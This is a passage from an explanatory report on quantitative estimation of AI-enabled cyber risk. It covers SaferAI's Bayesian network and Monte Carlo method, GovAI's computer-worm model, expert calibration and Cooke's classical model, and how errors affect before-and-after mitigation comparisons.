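SaferAI connects the distributions in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity is a node and an arrow from one node to another shows that the second depends on the first. Arrows run from the benchmark results to the risk factors, and from the risk factors to the total loss. When an assessor enters a higher benchmark score, the distributions for the factors change, and so does the loss.

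The network also records how steps combine. If an attacker needs every step, their probabilities multiply. If any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

where p and q are the chances of two independent methods. With a 20% chance of getting in through a stolen password and a 10% chance through a software flaw, the total is 28%. If trying one method rules out the other, the total is lower. An attacker who picks each method half the time would get in 15% of the time.

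In the last step, Monte Carlo sampling, the assessor draws random values from the distributions many times and calculates the loss each time. One draw for the ransomware example might be 130 actors, 14 attempts each, a 5% success rate and $180,000 of damage per success, for a loss of $16.4 million. The next might be 170 actors, 11 attempts each, a 12% success rate and $400,000 of damage per success, for a loss of $89.8 million. After thousands of draws, the assessor can report the average loss and the share of draws in which the loss exceeds a threshold.

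The width of the final range depends on how closely the four factors are linked as well as on how uncertain each one is. If each factor independently has a 10% chance of exceeding its high value, all four do so only once in 10,000 draws. Multiplying the four high values to get a high estimate, and the four low values to get a low one, would therefore give results that are far too extreme. If the factors always rose and fell together, all four would exceed their high values once in ten draws.

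SaferAI captures one such link by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects AI to help criminals a great deal and predicts 200 actors with 16 attempts each, while another expects it to help little and predicts 110 actors with 10 attempts each. Their totals are 3,200 and 1,100 attempts, which average 2,150. If each value came from a randomly chosen expert instead, some draws would combine one expert's actors with the other's attempts, which neither expert predicted, and the average would fall to 2,015.

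Each expert has the same weight, so one very high estimate can dominate the average. If eight of nine experts expected a loss of $30 million and the ninth expected $300 million, the mean would be $60 million. An assessor should therefore report the median as well as the mean.

SaferAI doesn't model the link between the success rate and the number of actors, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. Its range also covers only uncertainty about the average yearly loss, and the loss in any particular year can be very different. For example, a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 billion gives an average loss of $20 million a year. Experts might agree closely on that average, but most years would have no loss and a few would have a loss 50 times the average. Murray and colleagues think their approach probably understates risks of this kind and would model extreme losses separately.

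### Nine cyber scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI and outside specialists published a full application of the method, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. The nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight, and one human expert checked all their values for implausible ones.

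The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best performance available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's Codex, running o3, solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was that of a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

At the October 2025 level, AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss from amateur phishing rose the most, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's help with personal details and convincing emails. The estimates fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, perhaps partly because of how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. The estimated risks were significantly higher still with a model that had mastered both benchmarks.

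No single risk factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per actor was never the main factor, since the simulated experts thought more attacks would bring more police attention and require more equipment. The overall probability of success rose in seven scenarios, but not the same seven in which risk increased. It fell for data theft and rose for ransomware against large companies. There was no clear sign that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

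The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. It considers them useful mainly for comparisons, such as choosing which risks to address first, and for showing experts where they disagree. This advice is sensible because so much is missing from the models.

One obstacle is the lack of data on attacks. Criminals don't publish their budgets or failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Success rates for individual attack steps, broken down by type of attacker and target, are rarely available. Sources can also give widely different values for the same statistic.

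Defences also stay fixed in the risk models, even as attackers adopt better AI. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which would justify some of the increase in estimated risk, but companies will surely respond to some extent. If better monitoring cut the success rate in the ransomware example from 8% to 6%, the loss before mitigation would fall from $36 million to $27 million, even with the same AI model.

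The nine scenarios also don't add up to a figure for all cybercrime, because the team had to define each one narrowly enough to estimate. The team can't calculate a ratio for a kind of attack that doesn't happen yet, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant, because the baseline is zero.

The level that the team called state of the art is now a year old. Scores on Cybench rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% in October 2025. Since then, models have become much better at developing attacks, and OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Current models are therefore better matched by the estimates for capabilities above the October 2025 level, perhaps even those for a model that has mastered both benchmarks. The method gives no estimate for models beyond that point because the experts were not asked about them.

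### GovAI's model of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is narrower and models a single threat in depth. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The paper covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which it estimates caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

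Their model centres on one bottleneck, the development of what they call elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite one lets an attacker take control of a computer remotely, needs no mistake by the victim and works on more than 10 million systems. The main evidence that this is the hard part comes from a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers released such exploits, which the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. The experts and forecasters in GovAI's survey broadly agreed that everything else involved in making a destructive worm is much easier.

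A risk model with one dominant bottleneck requires fewer estimates than SaferAI's chain of tactics and can use a more direct indicator than a benchmark score. GovAI asked respondents to imagine a study in which access to frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months. Respondents then estimated the risk in 2026 if such an AI model were freely available without safeguards, and compared it with a baseline in which AI improved no further.

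GovAI estimated the risk by multiplying the attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm and the likely damage. It also asked survey respondents directly for the overall probability and cost of worm attacks, in case the first calculation had left something out. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 people in each wave.

| Estimate | Effect of widespread access to elite exploits |
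|---|---|
| Damage from the first major worm attack, from the risk model | Up by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year |
| Median probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more, estimated directly | Roughly tripled |
| Median total damage from all such attacks, estimated directly | Up two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year |

Both methods give estimates of added risk in the billions of dollars a year, although the first counts only one attack and the second counts all of them. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents had read an earlier version of GovAI's report and so their views weren't independent of it.

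They also disagreed strongly about some of the factors, including how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Such factors can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI gives 2,500 hackers the ability to make a destructive worm. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing one in a given year, the chance of at least one release is 22%. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is 2.5%. An assessor could not learn from any test of an AI system which of these two individual probabilities is closer to the truth.

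Halstead and Righetti describe their results as guides to the order of magnitude. The tripling isn't directly comparable with SaferAI's ratios, because GovAI's baseline already includes 2025 AI, while SaferAI's includes essentially no AI. Halstead and Righetti's model also excludes worms that rewrite themselves after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) has since described a working prototype of a related worm that uses AI to generate attacks as it spreads.

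The survey was also conducted before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. The median expert expected AI to provide this level of help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative, though they don't think the condition has been met, since no Mythos-level model was freely available without safeguards when they wrote. The damage estimates may hold up better than the dates, because they describe what would happen if the capability spread, regardless of when.

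### Berkeley's phishing case

SaferAI's network works in one direction, from a benchmark score to a loss. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use Bayesian networks to revise estimates as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., January 2026) proposes networks that combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion. Its phishing case study shows how to turn general findings about AI and phishing into measurable variables and connect them to estimate the risk. It considers more convincing messages, better targeting, automation and greater volume, as well as AI tools that defend against phishing. The case study illustrates the approach and doesn't set a definitive limit on acceptable risk.

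An assessor can combine expert opinion with data by treating the expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary set of observations. Suppose the assessor gives the 8% success rate in the ransomware example the weight of 50 attempts, of which four succeeded. Investigators then record 100 real attempts, of which 14 succeeded. The combined total is 18 successes in 150 attempts, so the new estimate is 12%, and the loss before mitigation rises from $36 million to $54 million. If the assessor had given the expert's estimate the weight of 500 attempts, the same data would have raised it only to 9%. The assessor should publish the chosen weight, because it is itself a judgement.

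Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. But SaferAI uses Monte Carlo sampling within a Bayesian network, drawing from distributions based on expert answers, which suggests that the contrast is too sharp. Scarce data is a problem for both techniques. If nobody has recorded how often AI-written phishing emails succeed, a network can represent the resulting uncertainty but can't remove it. The available data may also be biased, because companies that sell protection against phishing have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

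A network could also report its result in levels, for example a 70% chance that a model's phishing risk is medium and a 30% chance that it is high. This would show the uncertainty that a single level leaves out. Someone would still have to decide where "high" begins and how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society that can't be answered with statistics.

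## Testing whether numerical estimates are calibrated

The figure of $36 million a year in the ransomware example depends on experts' estimates of attackers, attempts, success rates and damage. If those experts are overconfident, the total will look precise but still contain their errors, however careful the arithmetic. Comparing many of their estimates with the true values would test this directly. That is practical for common events but nearly impossible for catastrophes, so an assessor of frontier AI also needs weaker checks.

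### Calibration curves and scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster states a probability of success for each of 100 attempted attacks. A calibration curve groups the attacks by stated probability and plots the share of each group that succeeded against that probability. If she is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal, so about 40% of the attacks she rated at 40% succeed.

Each group of estimates has to be large, because luck can move a small group's success rate far from the true probability. If 20 independent attacks each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 12% chance that none succeeds and a 13% chance that four or more do, which is a success rate of at least 20%.

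Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Forecasters A and B below are both perfectly calibrated, but only B can tell dangerous attacks from weak ones.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every attack | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| B | 40% for 20 attacks, of which 8 succeed; 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 succeed | 0.068 | 0.228 |
| C | 2% for every attack | 0.096 | 0.409 |

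The two scores combine calibration with this ability to discriminate:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = average of −ln(q)

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The quantity q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is p if the event happened and 1 − p if it didn't. Lower is better on both scores.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an attack has a 20% chance expects a Brier score of 0.16 if she says 20%. If she says 5% to sound reassuring, she expects a worse score of 0.1825.

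The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.999998, almost the same even though one probability was a thousand times the other. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 13.8, and a forecaster who had said 0% would score infinity. The logarithmic score is better at exposing false reassurance, but it can let a single surprise dominate a forecaster's whole record.

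### Interval coverage

For quantities such as the number of attackers, experts give ranges instead of probabilities, and the test is how many ranges contain the true value. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges, says she is 90% sure of each, and only six contain the truth. If she were calibrated and the questions were independent, the chance of doing that badly would be

P(6 or fewer of 10) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10−k), for k from 0 to 6

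which is about 1.3%. That is a good reason to suspect her of overconfidence. It is a weaker reason if she is the worst of a panel, because among nine perfectly calibrated experts the chance that at least one would do that badly is 11%.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting eight or more out of ten right. With 100 questions, she would have only about a 1% chance of getting more than 80 right, while a calibrated expert would almost certainly do so.

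The experts in SaferAI's cyber study chose their own confidence for each range, so an assessor would have to add up the stated confidences to find how many ranges should contain the true value. For three ranges given with 60%, 80% and 90% confidence, the expected number is 2.3.

Experts often fail tests of this kind. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate.

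### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed the classical model in the 1980s to use such tests when combining experts' answers. Each expert answers the questions of interest as well as "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the assessor knows or soon will. An expert's performance on the seed questions determines how much weight their other answers get. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study, gives the usual number of seed questions as eight to fifteen.

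For each question, an expert typically states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four groups, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The model compares these shares with the actual ones using

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / e)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the actual share in each group and e is the expected share. The expert's statistical accuracy is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, taken from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

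| True values out of ten | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th percentile | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Expert Y | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.008 |

Both experts have six hits out of ten, but Y's misses are all on one side, so Y's ranges are too low as well as too narrow. X's 0.10 is higher than the 1.3% above because the test uses all four groups instead of only the misses, and because it relies on an approximation that is rough for ten questions.

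The second score, information, is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. An expert's weight is accuracy multiplied by information, or zero if accuracy falls below a cutoff. Analysts often choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. If X and Y had equal information scores and both met the accuracy cutoff, X would get about 12 times Y's weight.

In practice, an expert's weight depends mostly on their accuracy score, because accuracy scores vary far more between experts than information scores do. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies in which the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

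A few people can therefore determine the result. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the weighted estimates of a patient's risk of dying within 30 days ranged from 12% to 51%, compared with 21% to 63% under equal weights. The weighting removed a bias if the residents really were better judges, but they may just have been lucky on the 14 questions, in which case it largely discarded seven other opinions without good reason.

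The estimate also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, an equally narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probability distributions keeps both possibilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports a real case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

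SaferAI's sampling combines distributions in this better way, but with equal weights. Its experts did some simple calibration exercises as preparation, but Murray and colleagues did not use the results to set the weights.

### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

Performance weights almost always beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, so beating them there is little evidence that performance weights are better in general. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an early comparison, which performance weights won in 44 of 45 cases, also scored the results with the formula used to set the weights.

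A fairer test is to hold out some of the seed questions when setting the weights. With ten questions, researchers can set the weights using eight, score the combined forecast on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42 of an extended set of 49 studies, which included 530 experts and 580 seed questions. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 42 such results would be less than one in five million.

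Performance weighting's wins came from narrower ranges. On the hidden questions, its forecasts had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights; a perfectly accurate source would average 0.5. For most purposes, much more informative forecasts are worth that small loss of accuracy. An assessor who mainly fears understating a risk might still prefer equal weights.

Earlier results were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen found that they performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then tested up to 40 studies and found that the advantage shrank on questions not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke use newer and better documented studies, though Cooke is testing his own method.

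Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which would make no difference if all the members were equally skilled. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could plausibly explain, so some experts are consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions.

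It is less clear whether ten or so questions can identify them. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the critics Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe consider ten too few, and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The World Health Organization study, by contrast, cites evidence that adding questions doesn't significantly change the weights. But stable weights would not answer the critics if the same few experts kept high weights because they had done well on the early questions by chance.

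Related questions make the problem worse. If five seed questions all depend on whether ransomware grew last year, one wrong assumption can produce five misses. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 related questions and found that the usual score penalised calibrated experts. On new questions, weighting experts by performance without an optimised cutoff still clearly beat weighting them equally. Optimising the cutoff put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and improved the results little or not at all.

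Skill also depends on the subject. In an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution did better than their students on technical questions, but not on general knowledge. Seed questions for a ransomware study should therefore be about attacks on small firms, for example how many such attacks a police force will record next quarter, or what share of them will start with a stolen password.

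Seed questions can test an expert's knowledge of attacks and her honesty about uncertainty, but they hardly test her judgment of how AI capability leads to harm, and the whole estimate of added risk depends on that judgment. SaferAI asks what criminals could do with a model that can solve a particular hacking task, and such a model may not exist yet. An expert could know everything about current ransomware and still misjudge how much that model would help.

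### Twenty years without a catastrophe

Numerical estimates of rare harms, like ordinal levels, have few outcomes to be tested against. If an event has a yearly probability r and the years are independent, the chance of n years without it is (1 − r)^n. Twenty years without the event have a probability of 82% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 54% if it is 3%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then give the lower one a probability of only 60%. It would take about 147 years without the event to favour 1% over 3% by twenty to one.

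The record can still rule out very high risks. If the yearly risk of an event were 14%, the probability of twenty years without one would be only about 5%. But frontier AI hasn't existed for twenty years, and a year without an event from a weak model is little evidence about the risk from a much stronger one.

Real estimates have the same problem. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. Twenty years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 94% at the lower risk and 74% at the higher, so that outcome would do little to distinguish the two, even though they differ fivefold.

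Higher estimates are easier to check. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts gave an average probability of at least 10% that the risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those averages are right, the expected number of catastrophes across the 18 risks is at least 1.8. If the risks were also independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most 15%.

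If no catastrophe occurred by 2030, that would therefore suggest that the estimates were too high, though not decisively. The risks overlap, so they aren't independent. People could also dispute whether some forms of catastrophe, such as the collapse of democratic norms, had happened. And if governments did take further measures, the forecast would no longer apply. Saeri and colleagues describe the values as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

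### Forecasts that have resolved

Near-term forecasts offer a partial check on calibration, because their outcomes are known soon enough to learn from. The largest record of such forecasts comes from geopolitics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament. Rounding the forecasts into coarser categories, including those that US intelligence agencies attach to words such as "likely", consistently made them less accurate. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule.

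The result is evidence that forecasters' finer distinctions sometimes carry information. If a calibrated forecaster believes p but rounds it to r, her expected Brier score gets worse by (p − r)². Reporting a 10% risk as 15%, the middle of a band from 5% to 25%, worsens her expected score by 0.0025. A forecaster with no skill loses nothing by rounding, since her finer distinctions carry no information. The tournament's forecasters answered many questions with clear outcomes, but nobody has shown that AI risk experts can make equally fine distinctions.

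The Brier score also understates how much rounding can matter when losses are enormous. Risks of 0.001% and 0.09% both fit in a band labelled "under 0.1%", and mistaking one for the other changes the expected Brier score by less than one millionth. For a loss of $1 trillion, they imply expected losses of $10 million and $900 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked predictions from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included specialists and superforecasters. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and by 2025 AI had advanced faster than most participants expected. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the probability of AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%,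 and specialists had put it at 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

Both groups clearly underestimated progress, though the specialists did so by less. One mistaken belief about the speed of AI could explain all four misses, so they shouldn't count as four independent failures. The misses also concern capability rather than harm, and a forecaster could have been wrong about the Olympiad but right about crime if criminals had been slow to use the new models. The institute found little sign that accuracy on near-term questions was related to participants' views on existential risk, so the record doesn't show whose long-term estimates to trust.

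A more relevant test would ask experts to predict the results of uplift studies before anyone runs them. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions of this kind. For the experiment with 40 IT students, an expert could predict how many more students would succeed with the model than with a search engine. The result would be available within weeks and would test the expert's estimate of how much the model helps, which seed questions about past attacks do not test.

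### Checking the factors separately

Some factors in an estimate may be observable even when the total loss is not. The ransomware estimate before mitigation assumes a success rate of 8%. If that rate is right, investigators who examined 200 attempts should find about 16 successes, give or take about 8. Thirty successes would be strong evidence that the assumed rate was too low, provided the sample was representative. But firms are more likely to notice and report an attack that locked their files than one that failed, so the sample would probably exaggerate the success rate.

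Checking factors separately can also reveal errors that cancel out. If 150 actors make 12 attempts each, an estimate of 100 actors making 18 each still gives the correct total of 1,800 attempts. The estimated total loss would be the same, but a safeguard that discouraged new criminals would look much less useful than it is.

SaferAI has proposed checking its models against data from security firms. One model predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per actor once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, and SaferAI's researchers think the increase should be large enough for those firms to see. Murray and colleagues add that yearly records showing no change would count heavily against a model that predicted ten times as much damage. Confirming a model's prediction is harder because AI capabilities and attack rates are both constantly changing, so a rise in attacks wouldn't show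 that a particular level of capability had caused it.

### Planted errors

An assessor who has no outcomes can at least find out whether reviewers notice mistakes. SaferAI's reviewer, who objected to all three of the falsified values among twelve, gave these responses:

| Attack step | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | The reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's systems | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested about 60% |
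| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

Each response was closer to the original value than to the false one. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

That conclusion is too strong for a test with one reviewer. He also knew that the model might contain false values, which would make most people more suspicious. The published account omits how many of the nine genuine estimates he challenged. If he had picked three of the twelve values at random, he would have had a 1 in 220 chance of finding all three false ones. If he had picked six at random, the chance would have been 1 in 11.

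Two of the objections were also mild, and a busy team told that its number is "a little high" might not change it from 90% to 70%. A better test would use several reviewers, give some of them models with no false values, and record what happened to the final estimate. It should also include shared mistakes, such as a popular but wrong statistic from a security firm, since a reviewer who believes the statistic won't object to it. Catching planted errors shows that a reviewer pays attention and knows the field, but the reviewer and the team could still both be wrong about the genuine values.

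### Agreement between experts

SaferAI also tested whether its nine human experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, the team calculated the rank correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far their best guesses were from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the guesses moved further from the average. Murray and colleagues report correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

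This measures whether the experts agree with each other, not whether they are right. If all nine put a success rate near 8% and the real rate is 20%, they would all score well despite being badly wrong. An expert with better information who confidently disagreed would score poorly. The measure is more useful for finding experts to question about their estimates. Looking for odd answers also helps with this. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

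Some disagreement between experts may come from how the questions are understood. In a comment on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment a starting point*, someone who builds risk models writes that experts often interpret even very narrow steps differently. When two experts are estimating different things, a scoring rule can't compare them fairly.

Agreement also doesn't show that the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts are accurate. In the ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the ransomware formula were 70% too low, the total loss would be only 2.7% of its correct value. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of total risk was more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

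Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. Even without outcomes, however, we can tell that the simulated experts made some mistakes. They sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task, although SaferAI had told them that it could also solve all the easier ones. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because the five invented profiles were too similar. SaferAI's prompt asked for well-calibrated answers and told the language model that it had been overconfident in the past. This instruction may help, but testing calibration still requires a record of predictions and outcomes.

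Other researchers have tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the estimates of language model panels and actual benchmark results. This suggests that the estimates may be useful for ranking, but it doesn't show that they are calibrated. Estimates that were all one tenth of the true values would still correlate perfectly with them.

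Cooke's weighting can also be applied to language models, which can answer many more seed questions than human experts can. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used it to combine several models' answers to an academic test. With five seed questions per subject, the combined answers were right 85.85% of the time, slightly less often than with a simpler global weighting. With fifty per subject, which would exhaust most human experts, they were right 87.42% of the time, more often than with the global weighting. But Cooke's usual seed questions already differ from the questions experts are consulted about, and academic test questions differ even more from predictions of criminals' behaviour.

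### Are existential-risk probabilities too unreliable for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, considers three ways to justify a probability of human extinction by AI. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases. The second is to calculate the risk from an established theory, as physicists sometimes can, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at forecasting ordinary events doesn't establish skill at forecasting extinction.

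Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that scoring rules give forecasters little reason to get very small probabilities right. A forecaster who says 1% when the true figure is 0.01% will almost never get a noticeably worse score. They still recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

The calculation for twenty quiet years supports their point about evidence. So does the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer. One of the best would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point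 on average.

Defenders of such numbers can reply that every decision about a risk implies some view of its size. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is treating it as very unlikely, and a stated probability at least lets others challenge that view. This is a good reason to write the number down, but it doesn't make the number accurate. If a policy works at both 0.12% and 20%, no one has to choose between the two estimates. The argument is stronger when a policy is expensive and worthwhile only if the risk is high, because then someone has to choose.

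Nuclear power offers a precedent for using imperfect numbers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes how American regulators came to need probabilities after experts recognised in 1966 that a meltdown could breach a large reactor's containment. The resulting study, WASH-1400, was intensely criticised when it appeared in 1975, and the regulator partly rejected its findings four years later. The post argues that the study was still valuable because it let reviewers criticise the particular data and assumptions behind safety claims. AI risk models can also offer this benefit. But nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves and use the failure rates to correct their estimates, whereas forecasters of human extinction have no equivalent way to correct theirs.

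The objection is much weaker against the ransomware estimate, because ransomware has a baseline, hundreds of attacks to count, and factors that investigators can check one at a time. An assessor might reasonably use a tested range for ransomware losses but refuse to enter any probability for extinction on the same scorecard.

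## When before-and-after comparisons survive errors in the absolute values

An estimate that nobody can test may still support a comparison. If an assessor has misjudged the cost of an average ransomware attack, the estimated losses before and after a mitigation will both be wrong, but the estimated percentage reduction may be right. GovAI has also said that relative risk can be informative. Whether it is depends on the kind of error the two estimates share.

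### Which errors cancel

In the version of the ransomware example with four factors, criminals cause a loss of $10 million a year without the model, $36 million with it before mitigation, and $17.4 million after mitigation. Call these losses N, B and A. The share of the added loss that remains after mitigation is

(A − N) / (B − N)

This is 7.4 / 26, or 29%, so the filter removes 71% of the added loss.

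Now suppose that each successful attack really costs five times as much as the assessor thought, in all three situations. The share that remains is then

(5A − 5N) / (5B − 5N) = (A − N) / (B − N)

If the before and after values are both multiplied by five, the added loss falls from $130 million to $37 million instead of from $26 million to $7.4 million, but the factor of five cancels and the reduction is still 71%.

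An error that adds the same amount to both estimates cancels in their difference but not in their ratio. If the true baseline is $5 million, both figures for added loss are $5 million too low. The filter still prevents $18.6 million of loss a year, because (B − 5) − (A − 5) = B − A, but the percentage reduction changes to 60%.

| Error in the estimate | True added loss before | True added loss after | Reduction | Loss prevented |
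|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $26 million | $7.4 million | 71% | $18.6 million |
| Every damage figure is five times too low | $130 million | $37.1 million | 71% | $92.9 million |
| The baseline is $5 million too high | $31 million | $12.4 million | 60% | $18.6 million |

To rely on a before-and-after comparison, an assessor has to know which kind of error is likely. A percentage change is safer if the main doubt is about scale, such as the average cost of an attack, while a change in dollars is safer if the main doubt is about the baseline.

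As with the sample row, the assessor has to say which loss a percentage refers to, since the filter cuts the total loss by only 52%. An assessor can calculate that 52% without knowing how many criminals there are or what an attack costs, because it depends only on how much the filter changes each factor. The filter cuts the number of actors by 20%, attempts per actor by 8%, the success rate by 25% and damage per success by 12%, which leaves 48% of the total loss (0.8 × 0.92 × 0.75 × 0.88).

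To get the 71%, she would also need to know by what factor the model had multiplied the loss. The error would then have to be the same in three figures instead of two. Suppose the baseline comes from accurate police records, but the experts' estimates of the loss when criminals use the model are a fifth of the true values. The true added loss would fall from $170 million to $77 million, a reduction of 55% rather than 71%. The total loss would still fall by 52%.

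### An omitted path and a fixed limit

Assessors can also leave out part of the risk. Criminals might use the model to search stolen files for secrets and then blackmail the owners. Their requests would look like ordinary requests to summarise documents, so the filter would let them through. If this path adds $20 million a year, the filter cuts the true added loss from $46 million to $27.4 million, a reduction of 40% instead of 71%.

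The $18.6 million is still correct, because the omitted path adds the same amount before and after. It would be wrong if the filter pushed criminals from ransomware into blackmail. If losses from blackmail then rose from $20 million to $30 million, the filter would prevent only $8.6 million in all, a reduction of 19%.

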